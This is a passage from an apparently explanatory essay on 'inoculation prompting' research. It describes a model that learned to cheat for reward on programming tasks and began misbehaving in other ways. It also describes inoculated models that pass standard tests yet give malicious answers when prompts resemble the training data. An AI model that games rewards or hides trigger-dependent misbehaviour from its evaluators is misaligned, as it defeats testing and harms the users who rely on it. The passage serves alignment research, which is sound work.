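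The models in both papers learned by imitating examples. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic applied the idea to reinforcement learning. Their model had learned to earn reward by cheating on programming tasks, and had begun to misbehave in other ways too. Telling the model during training that this cheating was acceptable greatly reduced the other misbehaviour. The model still cheated and earned the same reward for it, but cheating no longer went against its instructions.

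Inoculation can also hide a problem instead of removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that inoculated models passed standard tests but could still misbehave when a prompt resembled the training instruction, even if the prompt was innocent or meant the opposite. Training the models on their own answers or on examples that included reasoning reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

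They found the same pattern when they diluted bad examples with good ones. Versions of GPT-4o trained on a mixture with 90 percent insecure code gave malicious answers to fewer than 0.4 percent of ordinary questions. When the prompt asked for the answer as Python code, the rate was 25 percent. A developer who tests only with ordinary questions would miss this, so tests need to include prompts that look like the training data.

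O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to confine bad behaviour more firmly by combining inoculation with documents about AI. They invented a word for a "quarantine" mode and trained a model on documents explaining that AI systems may behave badly in this mode but behave well outside it. They then trained the model to give dangerous advice, with the word in every prompt. When the word was absent, the finished model gave such advice 21 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for a model trained with the same prompts but without the documents. The method worked for a model with 120 billion parameters but not reliably for a smaller and a larger one, and prompts similar to those used in training could still bring the bad behaviour back. Ordinary inoculation prompting did better overall.

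Inoculation resembles Meyer's experiments in that the context changes what the learner takes from the same feedback. But a pupil works out what the teacher must think of her, while the model in Tan and colleagues' account has less to learn because the instruction already explains the behaviour. If a teacher says she expects a pupil to cheat, her expectation may be self-fulfilling, but a developer who asks a model to cheat during training can make it less likely to cheat once the request is gone.
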